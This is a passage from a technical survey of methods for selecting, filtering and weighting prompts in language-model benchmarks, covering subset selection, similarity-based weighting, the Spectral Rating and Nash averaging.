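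That advantage is small on MMLU-Pro. The selected subset beat 92% of random ones partly because random subsets lose some balance by chance. Its entropy was 0.978, only slightly above the full benchmark's 0.975. In a nearly identical run that kept 281 prompts, the shares of mathematics and physics fell from about 12% each to 6.4%, close to the 7.1% that each category would have if all were equal. But biology's share rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. A distance rule selects more prompts from categories whose prompts are widely spread in embedding space, and there is no reason to expect that spread to match a category's importance.

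When prompts have category labels, taking an equal number from each category is simpler and controls the shares directly. Its fidelity was also at least as high as the graph method's on all three benchmarks. The graph method makes more sense when the prompts are unlabeled or the evaluator wants a rule for how many to keep. But it has many adjustable settings, and someone could try them all and publish the subset that favors a particular model. Kjorvezir and colleagues therefore advise benchmark curators to fix and publish the settings before evaluating any models.

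### Why fidelity can't show that a subset is better

Choosing a subset by its fidelity can favor one that leaves out a skill, as in the four-prompt example from the start, which has three algebra prompts and one translation prompt. Keeping only prompts 1 and 3, both algebra, gives the same order as the full set (A, B, C), so this subset has perfect fidelity even though it doesn't cover translation. Keeping prompt 1 and the translation prompt gives each skill half the weight, but the order becomes B, A, C, and the correlation with the full ranking drops to 0.5.

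Random subsets have a built-in advantage in this kind of test because, on average, they give each skill the same weight as the full benchmark does. A method that corrects an imbalance changes those weights, and any resulting change in the ranking counts as a fidelity error.

Low fidelity isn't evidence of improvement either, because a subset's ranking may differ from the full ranking only by chance. Showing that a subset is better requires a separate standard, such as a new sample of the tasks users care about. If the aim is equal coverage, the evaluator can average scores within each category over all the original prompts and use the resulting ranking as the reference. Kjorvezir and colleagues present the change in category shares as a description, not as proof of a better ranking.

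### Filtering out easy and similar prompts

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, use both model results and text. Their method removes three kinds of prompts:

- Easy prompts, which seven leading open models all answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. The filter keeps a random tenth of these.
- Prompts that probably appeared in training data, because all seven models choose the right answer with the same confidence when they see only the answer options.
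- Similar prompts, which lie close together in embedding space. The filter removes half of each cluster at random.

The filter cut ARC, a set of science questions, by 68.9%, from 3,530 prompts to 1,097. Kendall's tau between the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering was 0.95. On MMLU, the filter removed 43% of the prompts and tau was 0.98.

This is weaker evidence against redundancy than it may seem. On ARC, 64.4% of the prompts counted as easy and only 12.6% as similar. The easy prompts did not affect the order of the seven filtering models, and among the 29 models, only the weaker ones could lose many prompts that separated them.

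Filtering by difficulty also skewed MMLU further toward its largest subject, professional law, whose share of the questions rose from 10.9% to about 16.8%. The filter removed 12.6% of the law questions and 4% of those on abstract algebra, but 73% of those on high school government and politics. Removing half of each cluster of similar prompts does little to offset this, because it only thins clusters within subjects.

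Gupta and colleagues compared scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a standard other than the full ranking. On ARC, the correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.774. On MMLU it rose only from 0.764 to 0.776, and on CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.666 to 0.660. The ARC result is encouraging, but Arena's own mix of prompts is uneven, so agreement with it can't show that coverage improved.

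### Anchor points and item response methods

The anchor points method (Vivek et al., 2023) selects a small set of prompts to represent a whole benchmark. It describes each prompt by how a pool of models performed on it, then picks anchors so that every prompt has results close to those of at least one anchor. Each anchor's weight is the share of prompts it represents, so an anchor that represents 300 of 1,000 prompts counts for 30% of the score.

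The weights preserve rare patterns of results without exaggerating them. They also keep the full benchmark's imbalance, because a skill with too many prompts gets an anchor with too much weight. An evaluator could weight the same anchors differently, but the usual aim is to predict the full score.

The tinyBenchmarks method (Polo and colleagues, 2024) can instead group prompts by their difficulty and discrimination, which it estimates with an item response model, and can use the same model to predict results on the prompts it leaves out. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, compared several such methods using 100 prompts from each benchmark. On MMLU, choosing prompts by their item response estimates gave a rank correlation of 0.922, hardly better than the 0.916 from averaging scores on random prompts. On ARC, it gave 0.708, compared with 0.898 for random prompts. Choosing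 prompts by which models passed them worked better, with correlations of 0.927 on MMLU and 0.948 on ARC.

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the coverage of these small sets. The 100 MMLU questions released by the tinyBenchmarks team cover 46 of the 57 subjects, and the 96 released for metabench, another method based on item response theory, cover 37. Given the sizes of MMLU's subjects, 100 random questions would cover about 41 on average, so tinyBenchmarks does somewhat better than chance and metabench slightly worse. Even if sets this small covered every subject, most subjects would have only one or two questions, so an evaluator can't draw conclusions about single subjects from either set.

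### Covering a model's neurons

Wang and colleagues' method, EffiEval, is designed to preserve coverage directly. It records which neurons in one "indicator" model contribute strongly to that model's answer on each prompt. It then adds prompts one at a time, each time choosing the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Three questions about network security might activate mostly the same neurons, so after choosing one of them, the method would choose a question about law over the other two. The selection doesn't depend on whether the indicator model's answers are correct.

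Using Llama 3.1 8B as the indicator, EffiEval needed 2,082 MMLU questions to cover 80% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates. Those questions include all 57 subjects, as a random set of that size almost certainly would, so subject coverage is less informative than fidelity to the full ranking. Across 17 models, Kendall's tau with that ranking was 0.985 for EffiEval and 0.968 for random subsets.

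The advantage disappeared with other indicator models. When Qwen2.5 7B was used to choose the same number of questions, tau fell to 0.888, and with Qwen1.5 7B it was 0.912. Wang and colleagues explain that some questions chosen with the Qwen models were too easy to separate the models being ranked. Covering many neurons therefore doesn't guarantee separation, and one model's neurons may be a poor guide to the skills other models need. The best evidence of coverage would be a test on skills labeled independently by people.

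Wang and colleagues also note that preserving the original ranking, their own measure of success, may be the wrong objective for some datasets that test the same capabilities repeatedly.

### Selecting prompts on which models disagree

DISCO takes nearly the opposite approach. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that diversity among prompts isn't essential, and that evaluators should choose the prompts on which models' answers differ most. To measure how much the answers differ, they take the highest probability that any model in a pool gives each answer option and add these up. The total is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it approaches 4 if four confident models choose four different options.

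This differs from separability, which depends on scores. Suppose four models choose four different answers, one of which is correct. The total is 4, but the prompt's separability is 0.375. If two models choose the right answer and two choose the same wrong one, the total is 2 and the separability is 0.5. DISCO ranks the first prompt higher, because different wrong answers also help identify what kind of model gave them.

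DISCO trains a program to predict a model's score on the full benchmark from its answer probabilities on 100 selected prompts, instead of averaging its scores on those prompts. The program is trained on 382 models whose full scores are known. The table shows the rank correlations on MMLU for about 40 other models.

| Prompts | How the score is calculated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Average score | 0.916 |
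| 100 random | Trained predictor | 0.933 |
| 100 with the most disagreement | Trained predictor | 0.987 |

Coverage therefore depends on the predictor. If the 100 prompts include nothing on world religions, the predictor must estimate a model's score on that subject from its other answers, using the patterns among the 382 models. This works as long as skills stay correlated in the same way. If a new model were unusually weak in a missing subject, the predictor would overestimate its score, and the error would not be detectable from the model's answers to the 100 prompts.

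Rubinstein and colleagues also tried taking equal numbers of prompts from each MMLU subject. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.987 to 0.978, and they concluded that this kind of balancing isn't effective. But they were predicting the full MMLU score, in which law counts 15 times as much as college mathematics. The experiment shows that balancing doesn't help predict a score that weights subjects unequally. It did not test whether balancing would help measure all 57 subjects fairly.

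DISCO also needs many models to learn from. With 30 models, the correlation was 0.844, lower than the 0.916 from averaging random prompts. With 100, it rose to 0.969. The method requires the probabilities of fixed answer options, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or translations.

### Models stronger than the selection pool

Methods that use model results may remove a prompt that every model in the pool fails, even though that prompt could separate the next two leading models if they are stronger than any in the pool. Selection by text alone avoids this risk because it does not use results, but it can still change a benchmark's difficulty. On Omni-MATH, the most aggressive settings of the graph method lowered the average official difficulty rating from 4.9 to between 4.3 and 4.6, which makes strong models harder to separate.

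SMART filtering is fairly safe in this respect because it keeps the prompts that all models fail and removes easy ones, most of which a stronger model will probably pass too. But more of the remaining prompts become easy over time, and Gupta and colleagues plan to repeat the filtering as models improve. Keeping a random tenth of the easy prompts gives some protection against a new model that fails prompts older models passed.

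Kjorvezir and colleagues chose anchor points, a subset of the prompts, using 33 models and tested them on 33 others. With as many prompts as the graph method keeps at the 20th percentile, anchor points had an average correlation of 0.971 with the full ranking, compared with 0.979 for the graph method and 0.983 for random subsets. Anchor points did better than both only at the most aggressive setting. The researchers split the models at random, so this result covers new models of similar strength but not stronger ones.

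DISCO includes a more relevant test, in which Rubinstein and colleagues used models published before January 13, 2024 to choose the prompts and train the predictor, then tested later models. The correlation was 0.987, almost the same as with a random split. But later models aren't necessarily stronger, and all of these were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Rubinstein and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a sharp drop in prediction accuracy when the tested models outperformed those used for training, but they consider a split by performance an artificial stress test and a split by date more realistic.

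A split by date is probably the right test for someone choosing among ordinary open models. For a leaderboard, the stress test is the normal case, since the model that readers most want to know about is often better than all the earlier ones. DISCO's default predictor, a random forest, predicts by averaging the known scores of training models, so it can't predict a score above the highest of them. Two new models that both beat the old record may therefore receive nearly the same predicted score.

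EffiEval's indicator was an 8-billion-parameter model, and the 17 models in the test included much stronger ones from OpenAI and Google. The high correlation with Llama as the indicator is a good sign, but it covers all 17 models, which are widely spread, so the method could still fail to separate the top three.

### Arena-Hard

An evaluator can also build a new benchmark for separation and coverage instead of reducing an existing one. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which separated 87.4% of model pairs by confidence intervals, came from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. They then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics by embedding.

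GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each desirable quality it had, such as specificity, complexity or a need for technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. From the 500 or so remaining topics, they chose 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

Taking two prompts per topic protects coverage, since a topic with a thousand similar requests gets no more weight than one with ten. But the quality filter comes first and removes nearly seven-eighths of the topics. High-scoring topics included game development and mathematical proofs, while advice on flirty texting scored low. Sampling evenly from the remaining topics can't restore the ones removed, and if 40% of the remaining topics involve coding, about 40% of the benchmark will too. Li, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities used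 in the filter may favor technical subjects.

The benchmark was tested for separability and agreement with human preferences, neither of which measures coverage. In a second benchmark, built the same way from conversations with ChatGPT, the 250 selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.455 for 250 random prompts from the same conversations. The random prompts predicted the human ranking much worse even though they represented what those users asked much better. Many everyday prompts are vague or easy, which gives a model judge little basis for comparing answers. High agreement with people's votes therefore can't show that a benchmark covers what people ask.

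### AutoBencher

AutoBencher generates its own questions. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues have GPT-4 propose topics, write about 50 questions on each using sources such as Wikipedia, and test a model on them. The accuracy on each topic then guides the next proposals. After eight rounds of five topics, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separability is the mean absolute deviation described earlier. To measure novelty, the program predicts the models' scores on the new topic from their scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores, so a topic is more novel when it ranks the models less like the prediction.

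The factor of 10 only puts separability on a similar scale to the other terms. In history, the total rises from 0.46 for human-written benchmarks to 1.25 for AutoBencher's. Novelty and difficulty together account for about 86% of that increase. In mathematics, separability was lower on AutoBencher's questions (0.122) than on the human-written ones (0.178).

Novelty could protect coverage by leading the search toward skills that existing benchmarks miss. A separate rule excludes obscure topics in subjects based on factual knowledge by requiring each topic to have a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. But each run produces a benchmark on a single topic, such as Fordism or the Permian extinction. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 in economics but ranked 16th on Fordism. This helps find a specific weakness, but a ranking based on Fordism would be a poor guide to economics. Li, Kaiyom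 and colleagues leave diversity and coverage as goals for future work.

Noise can also raise the novelty score. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, while the models' scores on the final history benchmark differed from their mean by only about 4 points on average. Chance can easily reorder models that close together, and the new order would count as novel under the formula. Retesting the models with new questions on the same topic before selection would reduce this problem.

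### SSP-Bench

SSP-Bench generates prompts on safety, false statements, excessive refusals and privacy, then selects from them. Deniz and colleagues score each possible set by four quantities:

- difficulty, the share of models that fail a prompt
- separability, the variance in the models' results
- diversity, the smallest embedding distance between any two selected prompts
- novelty, the distance from the prompts in an existing benchmark

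Novelty here concerns the text of the prompts, whereas in AutoBencher it concerns the order of the models. Separability has the highest weight, 5.0.

Two rules limit repetition. The program removes near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and it adds a new prompt only if that prompt is at least a minimum distance from every prompt already selected. These rules prevent the most extreme narrowing, in which the benchmark fills with versions of one prompt that separates models well. They don't limit the number of prompts per topic, so a hundred moderately different prompts about phishing could all pass.

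Deniz and colleagues tested the selection against simpler rules on models that had not been used to choose the prompts. Their quality measure combines the share of model pairs more than 1 point apart with the stability of the ranking over three runs.

| Selection rule | Safety | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| Difficulty only | 0.947 | 0.861 |
| Three goals with equal weights | 0.927 | 0.863 |
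| Published selection | 0.954 | 0.863 |

Choosing prompts by difficulty alone worked almost as well as the full formula, so the high weight on separability seems to matter little. The comparison did not measure coverage, so a selection that narrowed to a few topics could score well, since narrow benchmarks can be stable and separate models well.

SSP-Bench gives the clearest evidence on stronger models. It chooses prompts with open models and then ranks leading models, such as GPT-5, on them. On safety, 94% of model pairs were more than 1 point apart, and scores ranged over 47.7 points, compared with 14.1 on the existing benchmark. Separation carried over less well on false statements, where all the models in the main table except one very small one scored between 85.6% and 92.9%. Prompts chosen with weaker models can therefore separate stronger ones, but this depends on the skill being tested.

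Reporting the four areas separately probably improves coverage more than the distance rules do. The existing safety benchmark that Deniz and colleagues examined averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. The combined ranking had a Kendall's tau of −0.02 with the ranking on new safety prompts. Using only the refusal tests raised tau to 0.67. A model that often refuses requests does well on the refusal tests but produces little text for the language tests to score, so the two kinds of results partly cancel out. Reporting a separate score for each kind shows where the models differ without narrowing coverage, as dropping the language tests would.

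## Weighting prompts by similarity

An evaluator can keep every prompt in a benchmark and still limit the influence of repetition by giving similar prompts smaller weights. If any two prompts were always either clones or unrelated, the evaluator could give each group of clones equal weight and divide that weight among its members. But similarity is a matter of degree, so any cut-off for grouping prompts puts some pairs in the same group and separates other pairs that are almost as similar.

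Berriaud and Wattenhofer avoid cut-offs by calculating weights from the distances between items. They write about whole tasks, but the same mathematics applies to prompts. They want the weights to meet five requirements:

- Every prompt has some weight.
- Prompts in symmetrical positions have equal weights. If all the prompts are equally far apart, for example, all the weights are equal.
- Near clones have nearly equal weights.
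- Moving the prompts slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near clone of a prompt has almost no effect on prompts beyond a chosen distance.

### The local voting rule

The rule assigns one unit to each point in the space that is within a radius r of at least one prompt, even if there is no prompt at the point itself. It splits that unit equally among all the prompts within r of the point. A prompt's weight is the fraction of all units it receives.

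For example, suppose three prompts lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 5, and the radius is 1. The points from −1 to −0.8 are within the radius of only the prompt at 0, and add 0.2 votes to it. The points from −0.8 to 1 split their 1.8 votes equally between the prompts at 0 and 0.2. The points from 1 to 1.2 add 0.2 votes to the prompt at 0.2. These two prompts have 1.1 votes each, and the prompt at 5 has 2. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48.

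An attacker can add any number of prompts between 0 and 0.2, and the group will still have 2.2 of the 4.2 votes, while the prompt at 5 keeps its weight of 0.48. As the first two prompts move apart, they gradually share less, and their combined weight rises from 0.50 when they coincide to 0.52 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.67 once they are 2 apart.

A simpler idea is to weight each prompt by the amount of space closer to it than to any other prompt. Berriaud and Wattenhofer reject this because close neighbors can get very different weights. On the interval from −1 to 6, the prompt at 0 would get a weight of 0.16 and the one at 0.2 would get 0.36.

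### Why near clones cannot share perfectly

It also seems reasonable to require that a group of near clones have exactly the weight that a single prompt would have in its place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this requirement conflicts with treating near clones alike.

Suppose prompts A, B and C are close together and D is far away. B and C are much closer to each other than to A. Perfect sharing gives half the weight to D and half to the group. Within the group, B and C are practically one prompt, so A gets 1/4 and B and C get 1/8 each. If all the distances within the group shrink in proportion, A becomes a near clone of B but still has twice its weight. If A, B and C were equally far apart, symmetry would give each of them 1/6. When the group is very tight, a tiny movement of its prompts could therefore change A's weight from 1/4 to 1/6.

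Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the equal treatment but give up perfect sharing, so copies still somewhat affect the weights of nearby prompts. In the line example, adding an exact clone of the prompt at 0 raises that question's total weight from 0.26 to 0.33 and lowers its neighbor's from 0.26 to 0.19. With unlimited copies, the neighbor's weight falls to 0.05. This is a weakness if the neighbor is a different question with similar wording.

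### Choosing a distance

The evaluator has to choose a distance before calculating any weights, and the axioms don't help with that choice. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give CoLA and SST-2, two tasks in the GLUE benchmark, as an example of similar tasks. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive. Both involve classifying short texts, but someone who cares about grammar may not want the two tasks to share weight.

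The number of embedding dimensions also matters. The neighborhoods of two prompts 0.2 radii apart overlap by 90% on a line but by less than 1% in 768 dimensions, where the two prompts hardly share any votes. A much larger radius would restore the sharing, but the guarantee covers only prompts at least two radii away from the copies. The calculation is also slow. For ten tasks, guaranteeing errors of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 3 million random points per task, and this number grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks.

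*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a faster rule that depends only on the distances between items. For a given radius, the rule links every pair of items no farther apart than that radius. Items with exactly the same neighbors, counting themselves, form a class. The rule divides the weight equally among the classes, then divides each class's share equally among its members. An item's final weight is its average over many radii. With radii spread evenly from 0 to 1, the prompts at 0, 0.2 and 5 get weights of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47.

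They also prove a limit on the total weight that near-duplicates can gain, however many there are. The limit includes a term that grows with the square of the number of original items, so for MMLU's 14,042 questions, the limit is uninformative unless the near-duplicates lie within about 2.5 billionths of the largest radius. The rule may do better in practice than this worst case, but on a large benchmark the guarantee covers little beyond exact duplicates.

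### The Spectral Rating

Kaisers and colleagues weight the directions in embedding space instead of measuring neighborhoods. Their Spectral Rating starts from another way of writing the average.

Multiplying each number in an embedding by every number in it gives a square table. For (0.6, 0.8), the table has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 in the other two cells. The sum of the diagonal is called the trace, and it is 1 for any embedding of length 1. Now multiply each prompt's table by the model's score on that prompt, and add up the results to get a table A. Its trace is the model's total score, so for N prompts

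average score = trace(A) / N.

Directions with many prompts contribute more to A. Adding up the prompts' tables without the scores gives a table C, which records how densely the prompts fill each direction. The Spectral Rating divides by this density:

rating = trace((C + γI)⁻¹ A) / d.

Here d is the embedding dimension and I is the identity matrix. The regularization parameter γ prevents division by near-zero values in directions with very few prompts. When γ is 0, every direction counts equally. When γ is very large, the ranking matches that of the plain average.

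The rating is still a weighted sum of the model's scores. A prompt with embedding v has the weight h/d, where

h = vᵀ(C + γI)⁻¹v.

Statisticians call h the prompt's leverage. It is lower when more of the other prompts lie in a similar direction. The weights don't depend on any model's answers, so an evaluator can calculate them once and use them for every model.

### Exact copies and regularization

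The effect of copies is easiest to see when the original prompts' embeddings are at right angles and each has its own direction. If a benchmark contains n copies of a prompt on which a model scores r, they add n × r to A and n to C. Their contribution to the rating is

(1/d) × n × r / (n + γ).

When γ is 0, n cancels and the contribution is r/d, no matter how many copies there are. In the earlier example with five invented models, the Peak Generalist therefore stays at 0.57 and Expert 3 at 0.33.

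With γ at 1, copies matter again, because n/(n + 1) rises from 1/2 for a single prompt toward 1 as copies are added. The Peak Generalist starts ahead by 0.28 to 0.17. Seven extra copies of the third prompt produce a tie, and an eighth puts Expert 3 first, whereas one extra copy was enough under the plain average.

Kaisers and colleagues prove that, as the number of exact copies of one prompt grows without limit, the change in a model's rating approaches

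(r − predicted score) / d.

The original prompts and the regularization determine the predicted score for that direction. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the change can't exceed 1/d, which is 0.13 percentage points for embeddings of 768 numbers. The gap between two models can change by up to twice that. An attacker could still reorder models with very close scores, or copy several different prompts to get a larger effect.

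The bound does little to limit the effect of a few copies. On MMLU with γ at 0, the leverages of all 14,042 questions add up to 768, an average of 0.055. Adding one exact copy of a question lowers its leverage from h to h/(1 + h), or from 0.055 to 0.052 for an average question. The two copies together have 1.9 times the weight of the original, so the Spectral Rating barely corrects the double counting. Deleting one question from each pair would work better. The rating does protect a large benchmark against massive repetition, because even unlimited copies of a question would have a total leverage of 1, the same as about 18 average questions.

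### Near clones

Regularization affects near clones differently. Suppose a benchmark has three prompts, each embedded as a vector of three numbers. Two of the vectors are 11.2 degrees apart, like those of MMLU's two questions about CO2 emissions, and the third is at right angles to both. The table shows each prompt's share of the total weight.

| γ | Each near clone | Isolated prompt |
|---|---|---|
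| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

With γ at 0, each near clone gets the full weight of a separate prompt. The small difference between them points in a direction that no other prompt covers, and that direction counts as much as any other in the rating. Two identical prompts would get 1/4 each, so the slightest change in wording would raise each weight to 1/3. This violates Berriaud and Wattenhofer's requirement that small movements have small effects. A little regularization fixes the problem, but too much brings back equal weights.

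Kaisers and colleagues tested near clones in the simulation described earlier, in which a specialist does well only on a growing cluster of prompts. Each embedding had 64 numbers, the near clones were mostly 4 to 5 degrees from the cluster's center, and γ was 1. The specialist overtook the generalist at about 100 near clones under the plain average and at about 10,000 under the Spectral Rating.

The protection eventually fails because the near clones vary slightly at random. Each one adds a little density in directions away from the center, and 10,000 of them add about as much in those directions as the 100 original prompts do. The specialist's high scores on the cluster then count in every direction. By the paper's approximation, the number of near clones needed to overcome the protection is inversely proportional to the square of their variation, so about 2,500 would be enough if they varied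 twice as much.

### Rankings on MMLU

Kaisers and colleagues also calculated Spectral Ratings for 76 models on MMLU, with γ at 10. The models form 2,850 pairs.

| Rankings compared | Pairs in a different order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average and Spectral Rating | 21 | 0.99 |
| Subject average and Spectral Rating | 36 | 0.97 |
| Plain average and subject average | 55 | 0.96 |

The Spectral Rating changed the order of 0.7% of the pairs. Among the models that ranked in the top ten on at least one of the ratings compared, it gave the same order as the plain average, while the subject average moved all but two. The choice of γ had little effect. Rankings with γ set to 0 and 10 differed on one pair, and those with γ set to 0 and 1,000 differed on 12.

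This suggests that MMLU's natural redundancy has little effect on the ranking, and that the choice between averaging over questions and over subjects matters more. The evidence is not strong, because the Spectral Rating hardly discounts pairs of duplicates. The 21 changes probably come mostly from shifts in weight between broad topics, and some may involve models that are practically tied. There is also no independent standard for which order is right. The result is little evidence about Arena, where repeated prompts are much more common.

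The same calculation gives scores for a model's weakest and strongest directions, called the Spectral Minimum and Maximum. In the example of five invented models, the Safe Generalist has the highest minimum. On MMLU, ranking by the minimum ordered 48 pairs of models differently from the plain average, and ranking by the maximum ordered 143 differently. These scores could help find a model's weaknesses, but a single extreme direction can depend on very few questions.

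### Weighting whole benchmarks

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) applies similarity weights to whole benchmarks. It embeds a description of each benchmark, then computes the benchmark's density by summing its similarity to every benchmark in the collection, including itself. Similarity is 1 at zero distance and falls along a bell curve as distance grows. The weight is 1 divided by the density, so two identical benchmarks that are isolated from the rest count half each. Unlike the Spectral Rating on MMLU, this rule fully corrects for such a pair.

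Their data are 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They put the benchmarks on a common difficulty scale, then added four copies of one benchmark at a time. The copies moved models in the ranking by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with density weights. The largest move with density weights was still 44 places.

The weights made the ranking harder to distort by copying prompts, but they did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation.

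The advantage of density weights disappeared when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its copies. The average move was then 0.76 places with density weights and 0.68 with equal weights. The original and its four copies each have a fifth of the intended weight, so the benchmark counts too little for a model with a score only on the original. Calculating the density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores on, reduced the average move to 0.15 places. Weighting Arena's prompts could cause the same problem, since different models answer different prompts there.

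An evaluator can also use similarity to give common questions more weight. *YourBench* (2025), a system that writes test questions from documents, groups questions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and keeps one from each group, weighted by the group's size, on the view that a concept with many questions is important. But some questions repeat because several models write them or because the source passages overlap, and neither shows that the concept is important.

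### Does text distance track what a prompt measures?

When the distances come from embeddings, all these methods rely on the assumption that prompts with similar texts test similar things. This is reasonable for copies with trivial changes. But for prompts that were only loosely similar, Kjorvezir and colleagues found that results on neighboring prompts agreed no more than results on other prompts of the same category and difficulty.

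Research on routing seems to contradict this. A router decides which language model should answer each request, and a simple one picks the model that did best on the most similar past requests. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that this works at least as well as more complex methods, and concludes that similar requests tend to favor similar models.

But much of that success may come from recognizing which dataset a prompt belongs to. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that over 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors came from the same family of datasets. Choosing the best model for each family, or for each smaller group within it, was competitive with using the neighbors. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that trained routers were hardly better than the nearest-neighbor method, and that all of them were poor at predicting which models would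 answer a given prompt correctly. Text distance can therefore separate law questions from algebra questions without showing which law questions are redundant.

Two other studies also give the assumption little support. Ailem and colleagues found that similar prompts had similar results on only one of their four benchmarks, the news summaries in CNN/Daily Mail. They suspect that on two of the others, the embeddings reflected similarities between the answer options instead of the reasoning needed. On tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, Lin and Lin compared the similarity of the tasks' descriptions with the similarity of the models' results after accounting for ability. The association was 0.01, with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.06.

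Weights that act only over very short distances are the easiest to defend, because they mainly affect repeated texts. Weights that act over long distances rebalance topics, which the evaluator should present as a choice about which topics matter. An evaluator with results from many models could base the distance on those results instead. But all prompts that every model passes would then count as exact clones of one another, even if one tests arithmetic and another tests refusal of a dangerous request.

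### Isolated prompts

A prompt may be far from all the others because it covers a neglected skill, or because it has garbled text, a formatting error or an odd subject. Similarity weights increase its influence either way. If the prompt at 5 in the line example has a wrong answer key, the local voting rule raises the weight of that error from 0.33 to 0.48.

Work on selecting training data shows a similar risk. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (2026) tests selection methods by adding artificial points far from the rest of the data, and notes that these points appear highly diverse. In *DUAL* (2025), a study of training data for summarization, the two strategies that chose the most diverse examples also chose more atypical ones. One of the two was random selection, so the problem can also affect methods that don't seek diversity.

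Regularization limits how much an isolated question can distort the Spectral Rating. When γ is 0, a question that shares its direction with no other question has a leverage of 1, as much as 18 average MMLU questions combined. Raising γ to 10 reduces its leverage to 1/11.

Concentrating weight on a few prompts also makes the score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has ten isolated prompts and 100 related prompts that together receive the weight of one isolated prompt. If the results are independent, a weighted score of 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the unweighted average. This loss of precision is unavoidable if the 100 prompts are copies, but unnecessary if each provides separate evidence. Before using the weights, an evaluator should read the prompts that gain the most weight and correct or remove the faulty ones.

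## Ratings from a game between models and prompts

Similarity weights depend on how well the embedding captures what each prompt tests. An evaluator can instead get weights from the models' results by treating the evaluation as a game. In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The players here are only roles in a calculation. One picks a model, another picks a prompt, and the payoffs come from the performance matrix.

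Players may choose at random, with any probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to paper, but nobody can do better than break even on average against a player who picks each option with probability one third. If both players do this, neither can improve their average result by changing alone. A combination of choices with this property is called a Nash equilibrium. In a game between models and prompts, the prompt player's equilibrium probabilities can serve as the prompts' weights.

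### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea for programs that play video games. In the game, the model player chooses a model and the prompt player chooses a prompt. The model player receives the model's score on that prompt, and the prompt player loses the same amount. The prompt player therefore looks for hard prompts, and the model player looks for models that can handle them. A model's rating, called its Nash average, is its average score across prompts, with each prompt weighted by the probability that the prompt player chooses it at equilibrium.

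The earlier example with five invented models can be solved by hand. At equilibrium, the model player picks the Peak Generalist 59% of the time and Expert 3 41% of the time, which gives an average score of 0.47 on every prompt. The prompt player picks prompts 1 and 2 26% of the time each and prompt 3 47% of the time. No model averages more than 0.47 against that mix, so neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

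| Model | Scores on prompts 1, 2, 3 | Plain average | Nash average | Plain average with a copy of prompt 3 | Nash average with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Generalist | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Expert 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Expert 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Expert 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Safe Generalist | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

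The copy of prompt 3 gives the prompt player nothing new, because picking it has the same result as picking the original. The two prompts split the weight of 0.47, and every rating stays the same.

The third skill's weight of 0.47 is also the threshold found earlier, where the Peak Generalist and Expert 3 tie. If one of them were ahead, the prompt player could lower the top score by moving weight to prompts that the leader handles badly. Nash averaging therefore tends to produce ties for first place. It also doesn't weight skills equally, since equal weights would put the Peak Generalist well ahead.

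Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, most of them programs, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first. They concluded that the collection had too many games that suited current programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

### Why the game needs a third player

A prompt player that looks for the hardest prompts will put all its weight on a prompt that no model passes. Adding one such prompt to the example would therefore give all five models a rating of 0. Marris and colleagues find this kind of evaluation unsatisfying because it measures models against the hardest tasks, when the aim is to compare models with each other.

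Comparing two models on a prompt involves three choices, one for each model and one for the prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore use three players, called the king, the rebel and the prompt player, with these payoffs:

- The king receives the judge's verdict on its model's answer against the rebel's, from −1 to +1.
- The rebel receives the opposite of the king's payoff, or −1 if both have picked the same model.
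- The prompt player receives the absolute value of the verdict, so it gains by separating the two models.

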